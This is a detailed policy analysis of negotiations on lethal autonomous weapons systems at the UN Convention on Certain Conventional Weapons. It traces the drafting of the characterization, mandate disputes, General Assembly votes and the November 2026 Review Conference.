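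The paragraph was still unfinished on 3 September, when in den Bosch asked delegations not to discuss it because he was "still doing some thinking", according to that day's United Nations transcript. The compromise put loss of life in the opening sentence, as Russia and its allies on this point wanted, and included their opponents' phrase "capable of", which in den Bosch said applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. He also recorded that the GGE had considered but not adopted tests based on design or primary function.

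To count, a weapon must therefore be able to kill, but it does not have to actually kill anyone. Harpy counts even though it targets radars, because its warhead can kill their operators. A drone that could only throw nets over other drones would presumably not count.

### From "functionally integrated" to "operating together"

An autonomous weapon can consist of several machines in different places. A radar on one vehicle can find a target, a computer elsewhere can select it, and a launcher several kilometres away can fire. The November 2024 draft described LAWS as an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. A delegation quoted in a United Nations transcript worried that this might exclude systems whose parts work together without a physical connection, and preferred an ICRC proposal, "a system including one or more weapons". The December 2025 draft used "functionally integrated".

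Russia and Mexico wanted the characterization to include distributed systems. Israel worried that "functionally integrated" could cover too much, because weapons rely on a great deal of outside information and the phrase might include whatever supplies it. The United States said the functions had to be integrated, so that the system as a whole, rather than any single component, identified and engaged the target. On 31 August, In den Bosch replaced the disputed phrase with simpler language about parts that operate together. He said this "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and would be harder to misread.

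Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. His EJIL: Talk! post gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two could be said to operate together. In a network of sensors and launchers, the device that spots a target may change from minute to minute, which makes it hard to establish in advance what belongs to the weapon. The word "capable" widens the category further, since a sensor that could contribute to an autonomous attack might count even if it never does. States might then have to include such equipment in their legal reviews of new weapons.

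Sari goes a little far in suggesting that individual components might fall within the characterization. The sentence requires the whole combination to be capable of all three functions, and a weather station, for example, cannot engage anything. But he is right that the new wording contains no test of necessity, and in den Bosch's assurance does not add one.

The change matters most for decision-support systems. The August 2024 draft would probably have covered some of them, because it included systems that only supported identification, selection and engagement. That clause was gone by November. Under the adopted text, software that recommends targets to an analyst is not a LAWS. If the same software sends its choices to an armed drone with no person in between, the software and the drone together appear to be one. Australia said on 31 August that it did not think the text was meant to cover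 decision-support systems that feed information to a LAWS. The paragraph has no such exemption, so the status of software in a network remains uncertain.

### The five examples under four wordings

The table applies each wording literally, treating the 2019 list as if it were a complete test.

| System | 2019 | November 2024 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
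| Harpy | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Homing missile, preselected target | Inside | Unclear: recognising the chosen ship may count as identifying | Outside | Outside, but unclear if it searches for a long time |
| Landmine | Unclear: it explodes by itself but chooses nothing | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| Decision-support system | Unclear: it identifies targets but is not a weapon | Outside | Outside on its own; possibly part of a LAWS | Outside on its own; unclear in a network with a weapon |

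It is surprising that the description covers Phalanx, given how many states wanted to protect existing air defences. Czechia warned on 31 August against covering defensive systems that have to react within seconds. Norway saw no harm in including weapons like Phalanx, because it thought they raised no particular concern about human control and later provisions could treat them leniently. A government could still try to argue that Phalanx falls outside the category. Britain maintained in 2018 that such guns detect targets according to a controller's settings but do not select them by their own reasoning. However, the adopted text does not require reasoning, and sub-paragraph (a) allows people to set the target parameters, as they do for Phalanx.

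Landmines are "probably outside" the description because a pressure plate does not compare or select anything, and because the GGE has left mines to the CCW protocol that already regulates them. A mine with sensors that could distinguish a tank from a lorry would be harder to exclude.

### Whether to reopen the verbs

Sari would return to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. He argued this before the September text existed, but the argument applies equally to the adopted verbs. He argues that bringing back "or" would not close the rubber-stamp loophole. If a weapon identifies targets and a person selects them, the person has preselected the target and the exclusion applies. The reverse, in which people do all the identifying and the machine only selects, hardly makes sense in practice, and it would still mean firing at targets that people had picked out.

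He also thinks that the three verbs divide the targeting process badly. NATO's process includes steps such as checking the quality of intelligence, which is neither identification nor selection. And no weapon performs either function entirely alone, because people write the target profiles. With a single broad verb, states could ask which selection tasks people completed before activation and which they left to the machine, which is a better question than whether to write "and" or "or". An operator who approves a machine's proposal without checking it would then have done only a small part of the selecting, though states would still have to decide how much of it people must do.

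The ICRC cares more about the scope of the text than about having three verbs in it, and its own definition still uses "select and engage". In August 2026 it described the characterization as the foundation for every later provision and urged states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. On 31 August it called the paragraph and its sub-paragraphs a package deal that states could not dilute any further. It was defending the July draft. The GGE later added loss of life to the opening sentence, so the adopted text is already weaker than the wording the ICRC wanted to protect. Norway's practical reason for keeping the description broad was that states will find it easier to narrow a broad description in later negotiations than to widen a narrow one.

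Sari's change might widen the description slightly and would not narrow it. But the states that fought to restore "identify" would probably want something in return, and a broader exclusion is the obvious request.

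## Why the talks have not become treaty negotiations

The GGE can do only what its mandate allows, which usually depends on one verb and its object. If the parties tell the group to "consider" a subject, it can finish by reporting what delegations said, but if they tell it to "negotiate a protocol", it has to produce a draft treaty that governments can adopt and join. The parties agree on mandates by consensus, so any one government can block wording it opposes.

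The CCW's parties have used the stronger verb, "negotiate", before. In December 2002 they told an expert group to "negotiate an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, and they adopted the result as Protocol V less than a year later. The word "instrument" left open whether the result would be binding, but Protocol V is binding. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Norway cited this precedent in September 2026 because specialists had met alongside the negotiators.

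### Mandates from 2019 to 2023

In 2019 the parties asked the GGE for recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development" of aspects of the rules and practices for LAWS. The group could not agree on any substantive recommendations before the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Many delegations at the conference still wanted treaty negotiations. India, Russia and the United States were among those opposed, and the US had proposed a non-binding code of conduct earlier that month. According to the group's report (United Nations, 2022), the conference instead told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

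Governments with opposite aims could accept the phrase "possible measures" because it could mean a treaty, a code of conduct or a list of good practices. The talks held under that wording produced two thin reports. The 2022 report noted governments' proposals without choosing between them. The 2023 report restated the existing rule that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and suggested limits on what autonomous weapons target and on where and how long they operate.

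In November 2023 the parties told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group would therefore write parts of an instrument but not the instrument itself, and no party had to concede that it would be a treaty. Norway later argued that the mandate had still committed the parties to something, since elements of an instrument imply that an instrument will follow.

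The group had three years, its longest mandate so far. The parties wanted it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Government of the Netherlands, which chaired the group. The group needed all three years and 30 days of formal meetings. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 offered no chance to strengthen the mandate early. It lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, Reaching Critical Will reported.

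### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters of a treaty took the subject there as well. On 22 December 2023 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4 (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia), with 11 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on LAWS, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to invite contributions from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry.

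The Secretary-General, António Guterres, published the results in 2024 as United Nations document A/79/88. One reply came jointly from 22 Latin American and Iberian states. In his conclusions, Guterres repeated the goal he first set in 2023 of a treaty by 2026 that would ban LAWS that operate without human control and cannot comply with IHL, and regulate the rest.

Supporters have brought a resolution every year since. Resolution 79/62 of December 2024 led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to countries outside the CCW. Austria and twenty other states proposed the next text, United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The autumn 2026 draft called on the CCW parties to begin negotiating an instrument. It passed on 29 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Belarus, Israel, North Korea,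 Russia and the United States opposed it, and China abstained.

These are the votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every UN member has a seat. The full Assembly votes some weeks later.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

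The United States changed its vote in the first year of President Trump's second term, but it already opposed a binding treaty in 2021, when it proposed a code of conduct instead. Under President Biden, it could support resolutions to collect views and organise consultations while still opposing a treaty in Geneva.

None of these votes can change the GGE's mandate. On this subject the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, and the CCW is a separate treaty whose parties make their own decisions. A government that loses a vote by 163 to 5 in New York can therefore block the same proposal in Geneva three weeks later. The Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself, but these resolutions have left that task to the CCW.

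### What the September 2026 report left out

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the GGE's last year. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states that were ready at the end of 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. Another 26 joined them in March 2026, many through a statement by the African group, and four more joined in the final session. Seventy of these 76 states were CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

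These states had endorsed drafts from between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, and the text became weaker in the last days of the session. Human Rights Watch lists the main losses:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- references to international law beyond IHL
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Predictability and traceability matter for accountability. Predictability concerns whether people can foresee what a weapon will do, and traceability whether investigators can reconstruct what it did. Without either, a commander can more easily say that nobody could have known. The adopted report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to in den Bosch, so the idea of predictability partly remains.

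Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on the changes, but does not say who removed what. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a human must authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission and targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after modifications. The US said that the group had simply needed more time on some issues, including when a modified weapon should go through another review.

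Turkey set out a narrow reading of the report before joining the consensus. It said the word "must" only restates obligations that each state already has, and does not show that those obligations bind every state as customary law. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it would not accept obligations from that treaty through the report. It also said that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one, according to the United Nations transcript.

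Many of the states that disliked the cuts still called the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. At the preparatory meeting the following week, the ICRC's delegate repeatedly stressed that the old mandate was over. Panama suggested that if the parties merely renewed it, they should cut the meetings to five days a year. Russia wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions". The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions.

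### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026 with a dispute over its agenda. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia blocked the agenda, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. By midweek the campaign Stop Killer Robots had published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The September count was 76, but it included only states willing to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

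Governments had arrived with very different plans. The US wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year, after 25 days of meetings in 2027. A middle proposal would have had the GGE negotiate a protocol by 2028, meeting for 15 days a year. Løvold reports that it had the support of a clear majority early in the week, and describes how the wording then changed:

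- By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night this became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same thing without the presumption.
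- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The 2:00 version was close to the 2002 mandate that led to Protocol V. Supporters had already given up the word "protocol" by then and could perhaps have accepted a text without it, so losing the verb "negotiate" was probably the more serious concession. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

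The conference's final document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, confirms the result and records that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the introductory part of their declaration, and could not formally review how the convention was working. It names no country that objected, so the evidence for Russia's role is Løvold's account of a closed meeting, and Løvold favours a treaty outside the CCW. A Swissinfo report quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) names the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate.

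Løvold also writes that the instrument has "no clear content and no settled legal status". Its legal status is open, but the document outlines its content. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to LAWS and how states should carry them out. The GGE must also examine whether the law needs codifying and developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, as the US proposed, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the parties in 2028, as the middle proposal suggested.

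Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the GGE must now draft an instrument, not just a list of elements. In practice, drafting a text by consensus will look much like negotiating one. But a government that takes part can still say in 2028 that it never agreed to a treaty. It will have two chances to block a treaty, when the GGE adopts its recommendation and when the parties decide what to do with it.

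### Would a binding protocol help?

Russia argues that international humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. In its working paper for the conference, the United States made a similar point and added that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. The United States prefers a non-binding document because governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changes.

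The ICRC replies that general principles do not give weapon designers and commanders the specific guidance they need. Austria fears that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" will weaken the law. The long-running disagreement over when an attacker must verify a target supports both arguments, because it shows that two armies can accept the same duty and still apply it very differently. A non-binding document could also clear up some of these differences, but a treaty could add prohibitions as well. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons as well as those that target people.

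Singapore's delegate raised a different objection, saying that many states would see a binding instrument as the "gold standard" but that it would hardly be effective if the countries best able to build and use LAWS stayed out. The United States, Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If Japan joined a protocol and all four stayed out, it would restrict Japan's forces but not those of its neighbours Russia, North Korea and China.

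The objection is serious for countries in Japan's position, but it doesn't explain why the military powers work so hard to prevent a treaty. Russia and the US could let others negotiate a protocol and then refuse to join it. They may want to avoid being outvoted politically, or to keep common rules with their allies. But India has warned against stigmatising the technology, and Turkey took care to deny that the GGE's text reflects customary law. Both concerns make sense only if rules can put pressure on states that have not accepted them.

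Supporters can also point to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which shows that a treaty need not wait for the technology to mature. The parties adopted the ban in 1995, before any army had used such lasers, and it now has 111 parties. However, blinding lasers were a narrow class of weapon that armies could easily do without, whereas autonomy is useful in almost every kind of weapon.

### Whether to leave the CCW

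Critics of the consensus rule say that it rewards obstruction, because the government that refuses longest gets the text closest to its wishes. The night of 20 November fits this description well. These critics usually propose negotiating elsewhere, as governments did over landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW parties could agree only on restrictions for mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they adopted in 1997. After the 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, Norway started a similar process that produced a treaty in 2008.

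The CCW kept working on cluster munitions until 2011, this time with a mandate to negotiate. The United States, Russia and China were ready to accept a protocol, but about fifty states rejected it because it was weaker than the 2008 ban. So a mandate to negotiate does not guarantee an agreement, and smaller countries have also used the consensus rule to block the major powers.

None of those three powers has joined either of the outside treaties. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. Supporters answer that both treaties made the weapons disreputable and reduced their use and trade, even among countries that never joined. But it would be harder to shame armies into giving up autonomous weapons, because the major powers regard them as central to future wars.

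A treaty could also come from the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The October 2026 vote suggests that a majority for a LAWS treaty might exist, but many of the 163 supporters want the CCW to negotiate it. South Africa, for example, called for a negotiating mandate and in the same statement warned against moving the talks to another forum.

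Panama has raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties have a conference called on a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough. But the conference would have to adopt any protocol the same way states adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus, so the countries blocking negotiations now could probably still block the protocol at the end.

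Outside the CCW, supporters could restore what they lost in September and add the ICRC's two prohibitions without needing Russia or the United States to agree. But at least at first, the rules would mostly bind the supporters themselves. Staying in the CCW until 2028 keeps the military powers in the talks, but they have little reason to concede more while they can agree to "elaborate" without giving anything up.
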